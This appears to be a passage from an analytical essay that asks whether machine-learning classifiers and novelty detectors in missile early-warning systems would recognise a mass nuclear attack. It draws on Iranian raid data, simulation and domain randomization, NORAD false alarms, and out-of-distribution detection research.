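Here R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians.

| Launch | Distance | Speed at burnout | Number launched together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran at Israel, October 2024 | about 1,600 km | 3.7 km/s | 200 in one raid |
| Iran at Diego Garcia, 2026 | 3,800 km | 5.3 km/s | 2 |
| Intercontinental attack | about 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | from one to hundreds |
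| Satellite to low orbit | not applicable | about 7.8 km/s | usually 1 |

An intercontinental missile is about twice as fast at burnout as the missiles that hit Israel, so its speed would be out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on Iran's raids. But satellite launchers are faster still, and countries regularly test intercontinental missiles. Including those launches in the training data puts the speed of a single attacking missile within the known range, which strongly supports the critics' view.

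Satellites have recorded hundreds of medium-range missiles at once and intercontinental missiles one or a few at a time, but never hundreds of intercontinental missiles together. China alone has built over 300 new silos for such missiles, by Whiting's count, though he did not say how many are loaded. A major attack might also come from submarines and mobile launchers spread over half the globe, whereas all of Iran's missiles came from one country. Such an attack would resemble the fast but dim launch in the toy example, where each value was ordinary but the combination was unusual. Whether training on smaller raids prepares a model for a much larger one is a separate, empirical question.

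Surprise is another difference. Before the April 2024 raid, Iran had promised to retaliate for an Israeli airstrike, and operators knew something was coming. Crews also had advance warning of Iran's attack on the American base at Al Udeid in June 2025, which they don't have for most launches, an officer told the BBC's *'Sparring in space'*. Commanders have since learned to bring in extra personnel when intelligence points to an attack. The combat record therefore shows how crews handle a raid they have prepared for, but offers less evidence about how a normal shift would handle an unexpected one.

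### When hundreds of tracks overlap

The April 2024 raid came close to a natural experiment on the critics' claim, because it used familiar missiles in an unfamiliar way. Colonel Ernest Schmitt, who commanded the Space Force's missile-warning unit, said that Iran had mostly used older missile types but was "using more mass and trying to time it differently".

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome* (2025), Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess recalled that in 2014 and 2015 the system was meant to handle "tens" of missiles at a time. In April 2024 it gave American and allied forces the warning they needed. "But it wasn't good enough", he said, because of latency (delay) and "mistyping" (some missiles got the wrong label). The Space Force's account of the same discussion, *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy* (Davis, 2025), mentions the latency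 but not the mistyping.

Schiess did not say how many labels were wrong, or whether software or tired people were responsible. His remark is still a problem for the view that a raid is only a set of independent tracks. If labelling depended on each missile alone, more missiles would add work but would not raise the error rate.

When missiles fly close together, the software can combine detections of different missiles into one track. Suppose a satellite looks at the same area every ten seconds, and two missiles are flying one behind the other, 20 kilometres apart, at 2 kilometres per second. Each covers 20 kilometres between looks. If the software joins the first detection of the rear missile to the second detection of the front one, the resulting track covers 40 kilometres in ten seconds, an apparent speed of 4 kilometres per second. In the toy example the mean speed was 2.0 with a standard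 deviation of 0.4, so this track scores 5 and the detector flags it, even though both missiles are ordinary.

The chance of such errors grows quickly with the number of objects. Two detections can be paired with two later ones in two ways, five with five in 120 ways, and ten with ten in more than 3.6 million ways. Tracking programs avoid most of these pairings by considering only nearby candidates, which works well for launches far apart but less well for a salvo from one missile base.

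Later in flight, the objects to sort include spent boosters as well as the re-entry vehicles that carry the explosives. Breaking Defense noted that sorting takes longer when more objects are in the air, and is harder still when a radar is out of action. Iran struck an early-warning radar in Qatar and at least one missile-defence radar in Jordan, and Defense One's *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (2026) described the targeting of American radars as deliberate. Destroying a radar removes half of the two-sensor check and leaves gaps in tracks that would otherwise look normal. However, any data recorded during those weeks can now be used to train software for future attacks.

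People have the same difficulty with large numbers of missiles. A crew of about six works on each track and two people verify it, following the same steps however many missiles are in the air. If each track took 30 seconds (an invented figure), one crew would need 100 minutes for 200 missiles, but an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour.

The Space Force responded by letting its Joint Tactical Ground Station release some tracks automatically, with operators supervising instead of approving each one. Schiess said it did so only in a specific situation, where it was confident that it would not "mistype that there's an attack against North America". Evidently the Space Force does not treat a good record against regional raids as proof that the software can release tracks without approval when the apparent target is the United States. An error there would do far more harm, which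 would justify that caution even if the tracks were equally familiar.

Before the second raid, crews trained on scenarios built from April's data, and engineers updated the software. In October an operations team led by Captain Olivia Lane tracked and reported nearly 200 missiles and cut processing times by more than 38 per cent, according to Ayre. This supports the critics, since experience with one raid helped with another. But the first raid had exposed the faults six months earlier, and a country under nuclear attack might not have that long to correct them.

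Combat data help less when a program judges the raid as a whole. Whiting's 6,000 launches in 2025 average about 0.11 per ten minutes, close to the 0.1 in the earlier example, where 100 launches in ten minutes were 333 standard deviations above the mean. If 500 of the 6,000 came in ten bursts of 50 and the rest at random times, the standard deviation would rise from 0.3 to about 0.76, but 100 launches would still be about 131 standard deviations above the mean. A detector that counts launches would flag the raid, even if another detector found nothing odd in any single track. The critics' argument therefore holds for software that labels single launches, but not for software like the Pentagon's proposed Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, which would combine many sources into alerts about threats.

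## The view that simulation can supply the missing attack

No satellite has recorded a nuclear missile attack, but engineers could try to simulate one. On this view, training data need not come from a sensor. If a computer can generate the data that 500 intercontinental missiles would produce, engineers can add those data to the training set, and a real attack would resemble examples already there.

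Radar engineers reason this way about military vehicles, whose radar images change with the viewing angle, the ground and whether a hatch is open. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, argue that nobody could measure every combination, so simulators are the only viable alternative. The argument is stronger for a nuclear attack, because nobody can stage one to measure it.

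### How engineers make a simulated raid

The American military's own simulators are mostly secret, but the work follows from how missiles and sensors behave.

1. Engineers describe each type of missile by its mass, stages, thrust and burn time, using intelligence and observations of test flights. From the fuel and thrust they calculate how hot the exhaust plume is, how it spreads as the air thins, and how much infrared light it gives off.
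2. They choose launch sites, targets and launch times. The program moves each missile forward in small steps of time, combining thrust, air resistance and gravity to update its speed and position.
3. They add a background of clouds, fires and sunlight glinting off water. Recorded satellite images can serve here, so that only the missiles are artificial.
4. A sensor model converts the scene into the data that a satellite would send down. The light arriving from a plume is E = τI/R², where I is the plume's intensity towards the satellite, R is the distance and τ is the share of light that gets through the air and cloud. The model then blurs the light as real optics do, adds electronic noise and leaves out whatever happens between two looks.
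5. Engineers inject the result into the real processing chain at the point where the sensor's own data would enter.

Injecting simulated detections into the real processing software matters because that software produces some of a raid's oddities. Tracking software that mixes up neighbouring missiles will also mix up simulated ones, and the classifier can then train on the faulty tracks. The Missile Defense Agency already tests real equipment against simulated threats, a method known as hardware-in-the-loop. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter in the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), lists five such ground tests in fiscal year 2025.

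### Why designers vary the settings

A simulation built on a single best guess will be inaccurate if the guess is wrong. Designers can instead draw each setting at random from a wide range, a technique called domain randomization. A real attack then has to fall within the range the simulations cover, but it does not have to match any particular simulated raid.

In the earlier toy example, a launch with a brightness of 90 was 4 standard deviations above the mean and set off the novelty detector. Suppose designers add simulated launches until brightness is spread evenly from 20 to 120. The mean becomes 70 and the standard deviation 28.9, so a brightness of 90 is only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean.

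The same method works on the size of the raid. In the earlier calculation, a ten-minute period with 100 launches was 333 standard deviations above the mean. If designers add a simulated raid of between 1 and 500 missiles to one training period in fifty, that figure drops to 2.3, below the threshold of 3. A raid of 500 would still be 12 standard deviations above the mean, but this would also drop to 2.3 if half of the periods contained simulated raids. Designers therefore partly determine how familiar a raid looks by choosing how often to simulate one.

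But the true value of every setting that matters has to fall within its simulated range. If there are ten independent settings, and each range has a 95 per cent chance of including the true value, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Widening the ranges so that each has a 99 per cent chance would raise this to about 90 per cent, but a classifier that must accept very dim missiles will be worse at distinguishing missiles from small fires.

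### Experiments with radar images of vehicles

The closest open experiments use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from many pulses sent by a moving antenna. Researchers train a classifier on simulated images of vehicles and test it on images from a real radar. Most of the real images come from MSTAR, a dataset that an American programme collected from the air in the 1990s.

In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, which pairs 1,345 measured radar images of ten types of vehicle with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the developers adjusted the computer models until hatches and equipment matched photographs of the real vehicles. In the usual test, which *IRASNet* (2024) also used, a classifier trains on simulated images with the radar looking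 down at 14 to 16 degrees and is tested on measured images at 17 degrees.

A standard neural network trained on measured images recognised vehicles almost perfectly from a similar angle. When the developers trained one on the simulated images alone, it did much worse on measured images. Their simulated ground was flat and empty, and their vehicles had no dents or dirt. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds that the uniform simulated ground reflects radar noticeably differently from real ground.

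Better training methods closed most of the gap. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, combined several techniques that help classifiers handle new data and reached almost 95 per cent accuracy after training only on synthetic images. But Camus and two co-authors objected in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) that SAMPLE makes the task too easy. Its simulations use models of the same vehicles that the radar measured, and its developers shifted the measured images so that each vehicle lined up with its simulated version. In a slightly less favourable test, accuracy fell to 66 per cent. Domain randomization, combined with training on images altered to mislead the classifier, achieved 75 per cent under harder conditions.

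Later work by the same French group used ready-made 3D models from the internet, which is closer to what an army would know about an enemy's equipment. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) ran identical vehicle models through two simulators that use the same approximations of radar physics but find and calculate reflections differently. Classifiers recognised 80.6 per cent of the measured MSTAR images when trained on one simulator's images, 86.4 per cent when trained on the other's, and 87.9 per cent when trained on both. The group obtained similar results with another radar and other targets in a trial where the team that trained the classifiers had never seen the test data.

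The 2026 study by Camus and colleagues tested the value of varying simulation settings. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the image depends on how rough the ground is. Leaving out these reflections gave an accuracy of 77.9 per cent, and simulating perfectly flat ground gave 79.4 per cent. With nine kinds of rough ground, each used alone, accuracy ranged from 82.3 to 86.4 per cent. When the researchers picked one of the nine at random each time they used an image, five classifiers voting together reached 87 per cent. With 3,203 test images, chance could move that figure by more than a percentage point, so random ground matched the best single type of ground but did not clearly beat it. Random ground is still a good option for designers who can't know which type is best.

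The remaining gap may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training on simulations. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026) reports 63.3 per cent accuracy on a newer benchmark even with the vehicles erased from the images, because the backgrounds correlated with vehicle type. The paper also describes this shortcut in MSTAR, so some of the near-perfect scores from training on measured images reflect where the vehicles were parked. A classifier trained on simulations with random backgrounds cannot rely on this shortcut.

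A rising missile should be easier to simulate than a tank, since a distant satellite detects it as a moving point of heat, without details like a turret or hatches. Warning also requires a coarser distinction, because a crew needs to know that a missile is rising before it needs to know which model it is. In the 2025 experiment, the classifier mistook a fifth of the T-72 tanks for the similar T-62, and when the researchers counted both as "main battle tanks", overall accuracy rose to 92 per cent.

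However, each of these images shows a single vehicle, so the experiments support simulating a single launch much better than simulating a raid. The researchers could also measure their simulators' errors, because they had real images to compare with the simulated ones. Camus, Houssay and colleagues concluded that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting simulations and validating classifiers than for training them. If the same is true of missiles, the lack of a recorded attack is a bigger obstacle to checking a classifier than to training it.

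### Official findings on raid models

The newest public assessment of American raid models is in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). It concerns missile defence, but the missile defence system includes the infrared satellites and early-warning radars that provide tactical warning.

The office wants the models independently accredited, meaning that someone other than their developer certifies them as good enough for a particular use. According to DOT&E, the models still need accreditation for representing current missiles, electronic attack, countermeasures and "realistic raid sizes". Accreditation has sped up, but significant gaps remain. Flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations have covered only a limited variety of raids. DOT&E listed an engagement against a raid of two short-range missiles among the new capabilities that the agency had flight-tested a year earlier.

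The Missile Defense Agency was developing a simulation of the whole defence system, but it removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. The test office says nobody can fully assess the system without such a tool. The office has also warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency can model them. It recommends "parametric" threats, whose properties testers can vary quickly and methodically. This resembles domain randomization, but it is used to test a system rather than train one.

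The radar software that sorts warheads from decoys also depends on such models. In April and May 2025 a Space Force command used modelling and simulation to evaluate the Advanced Object Classification upgrade on the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. The test office had approved the plan but did not observe the test.

GAO reached a similar view of the Next Generation Interceptor, a weapon for destroying long-range missiles in flight, and recommended that the agency use simulations that fully represent difficult intercept conditions. The Defense Department rejected four of the report's five recommendations, and GAO stood by all of them.

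The raid models may still be accurate. DOT&E, the test office, wants more simulation because safety, secrecy and cost limit live tests, but it insists on rigorous validation. Some validation is now possible for regional raids, because American radars have tracked Iranian and Houthi missiles in real ones. Analysis of real events has also helped the Missile Defense Agency improve software and choose features to add to its tests. For intercontinental attacks, DOT&E credits the defence system only with the ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. Simulations of larger intercontinental raids can't be compared with a real one, because none has happened.

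### When an exercise became an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter in a White House memo, *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the staff could not immediately tell the attack was false and correctly began the procedures for a mass raid.

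The scenario's output also appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounted that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. One minute before he meant to wake the president, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account but corrects the popular story that someone loaded the wrong tape. Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent its output to the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure.

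The error came to light because NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. Brown said officials noticed discrepancies within a minute and ruled out an attack in less than six, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the figure as eight minutes.

Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. Four months later, simulated data was mistaken for real data twice in two days. On 5 March 1980, a new west coast radar's computer classified a simulated target as real. The next day, an incorrectly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data to NORAD as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that crews quickly recognised both errors and that no forces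 reacted. Participants in the 6 March test had received 72 hours' notice. By 1981, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD had a separate test centre that cost $16 million.

In 1979, simulated data entered the system at NORAD's computer, after the sensors, so crews could compare the display with the direct feeds from the satellites and radars. Data injected at a sensor would also appear on that sensor's direct feed. Injecting data near the sensor makes a simulation more realistic for training, but it also makes a leak harder to catch.

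In June 1980, by contrast, a bad computer chip put the digit 2 at random into messages that should have shown zero missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that crews dismissed the numbers partly because they followed no pattern expected of a missile launch. The sensors had also detected no launches, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The senators asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack if stray data like these had come first.

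The false attack in November was convincing because its designers had built it to look like a real one. In June the crews took a departure from the expected pattern as a sign of error. A classifier trained on simulated raids would likewise accept a simulated attack as real, and a novelty detector trained on them would treat a departure from the simulated pattern as a sign of error. Suppose a detector trains only on simulated raids, with each setting drawn uniformly from the range shown. All the figures except the speed range are invented.

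| Feature | Simulated range | Exercise | Distance from mean (SDs) | Real attack | Distance from mean (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 20–120 | 80 | 0.3 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Speed at burnout (km/s) | 6.1–7.6 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Missiles in the raid | 1–500 | 250 | 0.0 | 400 | 1.0 |
| Detections missing | 0–10% | 5% | 0.0 | 40% | 12.1 |
| Novelty score | | | 0.7 | | 12.2 |

The exercise comes from the same simulator as the training data, so it scores 0.7 and passes without a flag. The real attack scores 12.2, because the designers did not expect jamming or damage to remove 40 per cent of the detections. A crew following the flag rule would believe the exercise and distrust the attack. If the sensors had worked as the designers assumed, the attack would have scored 1.5 and passed too.

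### How far physics limits the error

Defenders of simulation can reply that physics limits what designers can assume. A rocket must burn tonnes of fuel within minutes to send a warhead across an ocean, so its exhaust must be hot. Engineers can also check a plume model against recorded launches. In 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, the warning system already compared each new infrared signal with those of earlier Soviet missiles.

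Ballistic flight is even more predictable, because gravity alone determines the path once the motors have stopped and the missile has left the atmosphere. The earlier formula gives a burnout speed of 6.1 kilometres per second for a distance of 5,500 kilometres, the usual lower limit for an intercontinental missile, and 7.6 for 13,000 kilometres, which is the speed range in the table. Paths higher or lower than the minimum-energy one need more speed, but designers can calculate that too, so they could hardly be as wrong about speed as they were about missing detections.

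But a simulator can be inaccurate even when the physics is known. The two French radar simulators used the same physical approximations and the same vehicle models, yet their results differed by almost six percentage points. For infrared plumes, real test launches would reveal such an error, and engineers could correct it.

Physics constrains tactics much less. The size of an enemy's arsenal limits the number of missiles, and designers can simulate every number up to that limit. But the attacker decides how to use them, and can do so after studying what the defender expects.

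Simulation can cover only some kinds of sensor damage. If ten sensors each either work or fail, there are 1,024 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. But real damage can be partial, leaving a sensor that works intermittently or reports false positions. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts well before the land-based missiles arrived. The last nuclear explosions in space took place in 1962, before the first Defense Support Program satellite went up, so nobody has measured how such an explosion affects a modern warning network.

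Designers could allow for this by varying the share of missing detections from 0 to 100 per cent. The attack in the table would then score 1.5, and the detector would not flag it. But the classifier would have to learn to recognise attacks from very incomplete data, which a broken sensor can also produce.

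## The view that a novelty detector may not flag the attack at all

The objections so far do not challenge the third premise, that a working novelty detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. Many machine-learning researchers doubt that real detectors do this. If they are right, an attack could be unlike anything in the training data and still pass without a flag. A crew that followed the flag rule would then heed a correct warning, but it would get no sign of trouble when the classifier was wrong. The experiments behind these doubts mostly use photographs, which are very different from missile tracks, though the theory applies to any kind of input.

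### How detectors compute a novelty score

The earlier toy detector scored an event directly from its speed and brightness. Detectors for neural networks usually work from numbers the network computes. The network turns an input into a list of features, often hundreds, and its last layer turns those features into one score for each class. Some detectors use the class scores, and others use the features.

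Uncertainty-based detectors use the class scores. The network converts a score z for each class into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … )

The detector flags an input if its largest probability is below a threshold, say 0.8. If the scores for missile, fire and false track are 6, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.99 and the detector does not flag the input. If the scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, the largest probability is 0.51 and the detector flags it.

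Distance-based detectors use the features. Engineers calculate the mean features μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. For an input x with features h(x), the novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

d(x) = min over c of √((h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c))

The toy example used the same measure, but with two measured features and a single mean.

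### Why a dog can pass as a cat

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither uncertainty scores nor distance scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. An uncertainty score measures how clearly the network can assign an input to one of its known classes. A distance score measures how unusual the input's features are, but a classifier learns only the features that help it separate its known classes, and those may not capture what makes a new kind of input different.

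A network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95 per cent of test images correctly. A distance-based novelty detector was then tested on photographs of dogs. A network can tell a cat from a truck without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features it extracted from the dog photographs overlapped almost entirely with those from the cats. The detector had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen dog a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar image about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

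Measuring uncertainty worked no better in a similar test. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks.

A classifier can also be uncertain about inputs that aren't novel. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Networks were less certain about these images, and uncertainty-based detectors separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A warning classifier could have the same trouble with an ordinary launch under cloud that looks partly like a fire.

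### The oracle test

A detector can fail because its formula is poor or because the features it uses lack the necessary information. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of images from outside ImageNet's categories. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector never gets examples of the novel ones. If even the oracle confused the two groups on new examples, they counted that error as irreducible.

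The oracle could not clearly separate familiar images from the harder novel ones. The detectors lost further accuracy because most features were irrelevant to the task. When the researchers limited the distance-based detector to the combinations of features that best separated the two groups, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on the other sets. Engineers therefore need to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing the right features, and for a nuclear attack they would have to rely on simulations or guesses.

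Larger models helped, but even the largest in the study, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had over 5 per cent irreducible error on the novel images most similar to ImageNet's own. That limit is fairly mild, and a more flexible classifier might do slightly better, since the oracle is limited to straight boundaries.

Practical detectors fell well short of it. The researchers tested 14 models on the three novel sets, setting the threshold of the largest-probability detector so that it passed 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, it also passed 66.5 per cent of the novel images. On the novel set most similar to the familiar images, it passed 83 per cent with a small network and 56 per cent with the largest.

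### Attempts to repair the detectors

One popular remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. In Li and colleagues' test, it improved detection of most new kinds of image but cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A warning classifier trained this way could make more mistakes about ordinary missiles seen in bad conditions.

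Another remedy is to add a class of examples for "anything else". The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Simulated raids could fill such a class in a warning classifier, but the class would be reliable only for attacks that resembled the simulations.

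Generative models learn how probable each possible input is, so a detector can flag improbable inputs without using classes. This seems better suited to detecting novelty, but the results have been strange. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) reported in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a model trained on pictures of clothing rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing. They found that such models learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in many kinds of image. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model, a newer type used in many image generators, was decent at detecting unfamiliar plants and animals but still failed badly on close-ups of textures.

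Even a perfect generative model may not be the best detector. In an example from the same paper, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although novel inputs are far more common near 2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A wrong model, centred very far to the left, ranks inputs by how far right they are, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The wrong model does better because its centre happens to be on the opposite side from the novel inputs, and nobody could choose that side without knowing where the novel inputs lie.

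### Why an improbable input need not be anomalous

Suppose half of a photo collection shows dogs, spread evenly over 1,000 breeds, and half shows cats, spread evenly over only 10 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat. This difference doesn't help find pictures of other animals. Li and colleagues use the example to argue that a detector should ignore details that don't matter for its task, but someone has to decide which details those are.

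The most probable input can be an anomaly too. Take 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The point where all 100 equal 0 has the highest probability density, which is probability per unit of space. Yet 95 per cent of real samples lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from that point, because small deviations in 100 features add up. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposed testing whether an input's density is typical of the training data, not just high. This could help with computer-generated test data. A distance-based detector would pass an artificial track with every feature at its average value, because its distance would be 0, but a typicality test would flag it.

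Whether a track counts as typical also depends on which statistic the test uses. If the test used the average of the 100 features, which is close to 0 for ordinary samples, the artificial track would look normal.

A further difficulty is that density depends on the units of measurement. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020), the authors showed that an invertible change of coordinates can reverse which of two inputs looks more unusual, although it neither adds nor removes information. If y = f(x), the new density is:

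p(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose engineers record a launch's brightness either directly or as its natural logarithm, a common choice for quantities that span a wide range. The slope of the logarithm is 1 divided by the brightness, so the formula multiplies each density by the brightness. With invented densities, the ranking reverses:

| Launch | Brightness | Density on the direct scale | Density on the logarithmic scale |
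|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 10 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Bright | 100 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

A detector that flags low densities could flag the bright launch on the direct scale and the dim one on the logarithmic scale. Le Lan and Dinh also showed that, under weak assumptions, changing coordinates can make the density uniform, so that no input stands out. They concluded that engineers must state their prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly. Engineers can partly do this for missile warning, since they know that the number of simultaneous launches matters more than the exact shade of a plume.

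### Why no detector catches every novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that any detector that scores inputs one at a time will do no better than random guessing on some novel distributions, even if it uses the exact training distribution.

The toy detector can miss a new type of missile because it scores launches by their distance from the mean and ignores direction. A new type could always be faster and dimmer than average, yet have distances spread in the same way as those of ordinary launches. At a threshold of 3, the detector would flag 1.1 per cent of these missiles, the same rate as for ordinary launches. It would flag many more if it accounted for the correlation between speed and brightness, but some other new type would then match the scores of ordinary launches.

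Zhang and colleagues instead attributed the strange results with clothing and digits to errors in the models' estimates, since a correct model of clothing pictures should give digits a probability of zero.

Researchers then asked when a detector can learn its task at all. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The task is learnable if one algorithm approaches the best achievable performance as its training data grow, whichever of the permitted novelties it later encounters. In the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the researchers proved that the task is unlearnable without restrictions on the data, because familiar and novel inputs may overlap. It can be unlearnable even when they do not overlap. They concluded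 that nobody should expect a "universally working" detector and that different situations need different algorithms.

Newer theory is more encouraging. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the earlier work and showed that separation between familiar and novel inputs is not enough on its own, even under a weaker definition of learning. But under that definition, detection is learnable if the gap between them has a known width. The detector accepts everything within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are easier than the worst case.

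These proofs show that some novelties are undetectable, but they do not show that a nuclear attack is one of them. If the detector counts launches, a raid of 400 missiles is very far from any past raid, but a single missile of a familiar type may not differ from past raids at all. An attacker can also look for a detector's blind spots, so good average performance is less reassuring in war than it is with photographs.

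### One track at a time

A classifier can separate missiles from fires mainly by motion, since a fire stays in roughly the same place. If its features record little else, they will be nearly identical for a test launch over the ocean and a missile on its way to a city. They will also be the same whether the missile flies alone or with 399 others, unless the input includes the number of tracks. Any novelty score that depends only on those features will be the same too, so each missile in a mass raid could look entirely ordinary to the detector.

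Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) built an experimental air-combat program with this design. In *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion*, they trained neural networks to predict how closely a missile would pass an uncrewed F-16 that tried to evade it, using 50,000 simulated single-missile encounters for each of eight manoeuvres. The networks' ten inputs describe the aircraft and one missile launch. When three, four or six missiles approach, the program runs the networks on each missile in turn and keeps the smallest predicted miss distance for each manoeuvre.

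This is a sensible way to choose a manoeuvre, because it works for any number of missiles and the closest one is the most dangerous. But a novelty detector attached to these networks would give a missile the same score whether it came alone or with five others. The number of missiles is much of the evidence in attack assessment, so ignoring it would be a serious flaw.

A raid would still produce some flags if crowding led the software to join detections from different missiles into impossible tracks. Engineers could also test the tracks as a group. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a new statistical test for single inputs, sets aside an earlier method because it works only on groups, but testing groups would be an advantage in a raid. Suppose each of 200 missiles is one standard deviation brighter than average. A detector with a threshold of three standard deviations would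 flag none of them. If ordinary launches vary independently, however, the standard deviation of the average brightness of 200 launches is 1/√200, or about 0.07, of that for a single launch, so the raid's average is about 14 standard deviations above normal.

### Four possible outcomes

A novelty detector can flag an attack or not, and the classifier can recognise it or miss it. The table shows how often each combination occurs for three hypothetical detectors, assuming the classifier recognises 90 per cent of attacks. The first detector flags 95 per cent of attacks. The second flags 2 per cent, hardly more than its rate for ordinary launches. The third flags every attack that the classifier misses and no others. The figures for the first two assume that flags and classification errors are independent.

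| Outcome | What a crew following the flag rule does | Detector flags 95% | Detector flags 2% | Detector flags only errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, recognised | Disregards a correct warning | 85.5% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Flagged, missed | Distrusts a wrong label and may look again | 9.5% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Unflagged, recognised | Heeds a correct warning | 4.5% | 88.2% | 90% |
| Unflagged, missed | Accepts a wrong label | 0.5% | 9.8% | 0% |

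If the critics of the third premise are right, real detectors resemble the one that flags 2 per cent, and the flag rule suppresses few correct warnings. But 9.8 per cent of attacks would then get a wrong label and no flag. For example, the classifier might label a weapon that enters orbit a "space launch" with high confidence, and the crew would depend on other sensors or their own judgement to notice the mistake.

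### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that a safety monitor needs to catch only the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, not every new input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) recommends judging monitors by this standard, and calls an input out-of-model-scope if the classifier gets it wrong, whether or not the input is new.

In one example, a network correctly classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary photographs and 80.4 per cent of brightened versions. A monitor that flagged every brightened image would discard about four correct labels for each wrong one. The same could happen with an attack that used familiar missiles in unusual conditions.

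Novelty detection also misses errors on familiar inputs. The researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the right answers, and tested it with two networks on 27 sets of altered or unfamiliar images. When the images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7 per cent of the networks' errors in most tests. It missed more when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

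*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) develops the idea further by proposing a monitor that checks whether an image has activated the internal features the network relies on, and discards the output if it has not. A similar monitor for missile warning might check for the features that indicate a rising rocket. It would not flag a correctly labelled missile just because hundreds of others were in the air.

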